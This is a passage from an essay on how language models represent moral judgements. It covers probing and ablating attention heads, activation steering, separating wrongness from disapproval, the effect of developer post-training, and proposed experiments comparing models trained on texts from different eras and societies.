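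In each of 14 models, Liga and colleagues identified ten attention heads (components that carry information from one word to another) that strongly influenced moral answers. A probe trained on the output of these heads could tell which of the five standards a phrase involved 83% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A control probe trained on ten random heads also scored 83%, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that moral information is concentrated in the influential heads.

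To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the model's internal activity, for example by removing a component or a signal, and see whether its answer changes. The same study tried this on 400 short scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, half of them acceptable, such as teaching a dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference between the models' ratings of the two halves by 37 to 39%, while removing ten random heads reduced it by 1 to 3%.

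Another method, called steering, is to add a signal. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

*h′ = h + αv*

where *h* is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, *v* is a direction that stands for something such as care or fairness, and *α* sets how strongly to push. A negative *α* pushes the other way. If the model's answers change as expected when *α* grows, the direction can influence them. Sauter and Schirmer used steering to control how much the circumstances of a dilemma shift a model's verdict.

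Liga and colleagues computed a steering direction from pairs of phrases that had nothing to do with morality, such as inspecting a tent before a camping trip and forgetting to. Adding this direction also raised ratings of moral conduct in all 14 models. The models therefore seem to use a general signal for better and worse in both moral and non-moral judgements.

The models also represent which standard is at stake, but this signal has only a small effect on their preferences. In eight of the smaller models, the researchers removed or altered the direction linked to moral words. In seven of these, the preference for the morally better phrase fell by 2 to 11%, while other preferences fell by less or not at all. The signal also reflects more than topic. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases with nearly the same words, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and without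 fastening your own, where the first puts somebody else at risk. A probe trained on other phrases identified the moral one in 90% of these pairs.

Steering and removal also have limits. A model may hold the same information in several places, so removing one copy can change little even if the model uses that information. Strong steering can produce answers through a process the model would never normally use. Researchers therefore need to compare the effects with those of intervening on random components, as Liga and colleagues did.

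### Separating "wrong" from "disapproved of"

None of these experiments separates wrongness from disapproval. In one of Liga and colleagues' pairs, somebody either comforts or mocks a crying child. Mocking the child is cruel, and nearly everybody disapproves of it, so a signal that distinguishes the two phrases could be tracking wrongness or disapproval.

*Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) deals with a similar problem. It studies whether a model reasons from rules or from consequences, and has to separate this from whether the model's verdict is favourable. It therefore pairs each style of reasoning with each kind of verdict. We could do the same with Ilse. She either trips the old man or helps him, and the town either approves or disapproves, which makes four kinds of case. Because harm and approval vary separately, a probe for one cannot succeed by reading the other.

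The researcher would then remove each signal in turn. These are the results we would expect from the three invented models:

| | Removing the signal for harm | Removing the signal for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (features) | Its verdicts on Ilse change a lot | Its verdicts hardly change |
| Model B (approval) | Its verdicts hardly change | Its verdicts change a lot |
| Model C (verdicts people write) | Its verdicts change mainly if the signal depends on familiar words | Its verdicts hardly change |

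After each removal, the researcher should also check that the models can still answer simple questions, such as whether the old man fell. If Model A can no longer follow the story, a changed verdict is not evidence about harm in particular.

This would be stronger evidence than the changed verdicts in the last section, because it could show which information inside the model produced them. But it would still be evidence about what the model treats as grounds. The anchors of a category are outside the model, just as they are outside a cashier. Studying a cashier's brain might show us how the cashier recognises a dollar, but not why bills from the Bureau are dollars.

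### What developers add

Most people use models that have had further training after learning from text. In this training, developers reward answers that people or other models prefer. Many developers also train the model to follow a document they write about how it should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which it revises from time to time. A model's condition for wrongness could therefore have come from at least two places, the practices of the many people who wrote its training text and the decisions of a few of the developer's employees.

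Liga and colleagues compared seven models before and after such training. Which heads mattered for moral answers changed little, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, but the size of their effects changed more. It fell by 13% to 48% in the four smallest models. Among the three larger ones, it fell by 14% in one and rose by 13% and 20% in the other two. This suggests that later training mostly adjusted what the models had already learned from text. The comparison may understate the change, though, because the researchers gave the later-trained models plain text to complete instead of the chat format they were trained to use.

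Later training can change which answers a model gives. This is probably why GPT-5.5 often declined to take a side on Yakura and colleagues' topics, so those answers are not good evidence that the model is morally neutral.

A written code can anchor what counts as an acceptable answer by a company's standards. Suppose a company decides that its model must never help anyone get round a rule. The company could change that decision next week, much as Tahko could change what counts as a C-rock. The decision does not make it wrong to help a slave escape. But if the model learned to use "wrong" for whatever the code forbids, it would call helping the slave "wrong". It would then be using a moral word for the company's category, as a model does when we tell it to call an act "wrong" only if the elders have forbidden it.

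The two sources are usually hard to separate, because the employees who write a code learned their morality from the same society as everybody else. A ban on helping people torture animals, for example, reflects a common practice as well as a company decision. The sources are easiest to separate where the code departs from common opinion. If a model's answer on such a case changes after later training, and the answer of a copy without that training does not, the later training caused the change.

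### What agreement and disagreement would show

Suppose Talkie and its modern twin both condemn the boys who stone the dog. A realist can say both models have learned a principle that holds regardless of what anyone thinks. But the models may agree because the two societies had the same practice. English speakers condemned this sort of cruelty in both periods, and the British parliament outlawed cruelty to dogs in 1835.

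Suppose the models give different verdicts on spanking, even after we have checked that they give the same answers about its effects. Someone who thinks practices anchor wrongness can say that each model has correctly learned its own society's category. A realist can say that one of the societies was mistaken and that its model has learned the mistake. As with Moral Twin Earth, both descriptions fit the models' outputs.

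| | If practices anchor wrongness | If wrongness has no anchors in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The models agree | The two societies' practices set the same condition | Both models learned the same principle, or the same mistake |
| The models disagree | The practices set different conditions, and each model may be right about its own | At least one model has learned a mistake |

Agreement would be more surprising if a model trained only on the writing of people who defended slavery condemned it anyway. That would be good evidence against the verdict hypothesis, since the model would not be repeating its training text. But it could have derived the verdict from the same writers' condemnation of kidnapping and cruelty, as the London reformers of 1787 may have done. Its picture of its society's morality would then be more accurate than the society's own, which is possible whether or not practices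 anchor that morality.

Some other explanations have nothing to do with either view. Two models may agree because the same modern model rated their answers in training. They may disagree because one of them is less capable, has learned false facts, or understands a word differently. Researchers can do something about these:

1. *Train the models alike.* They should have the same design, amount of computation and quality of text, as Talkie and its twin nearly do. The researcher should compare them first without any later training, and then with the same later training.
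2. *Correct the facts.* Before asking whether spanking is wrong, ask each model what spanking does to children. Then state the effects in the prompt and ask for the verdict again. If the disagreement disappears, it was about the act and not about the condition.
3. *Change only the verdicts.* This is the experiment with two Delphis, in which people from two societies judge the same descriptions.
4. *Compare societies that had little contact.* *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model with a cutoff in 1840. If it agreed with a model trained on English text from before that date, neither society is likely to have simply borrowed its verdict from the other. They could still have developed the same practice separately, since every society has to discourage violence.
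5. *Take the verdicts out.* The researcher removes moral judgements from the training text and leaves the descriptions of what people did and how it affected others. The model then sees a few examples of wrong acts and has to classify new ones. This would show how much it can learn from features alone, but words like "murder" and "betray" describe an act and condemn it at the same time, so the text would be hard to clean.

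Correcting the facts is the easiest of these because it needs no new training. Talkie's claims about spanking and mixed marriages would be a good place to start.
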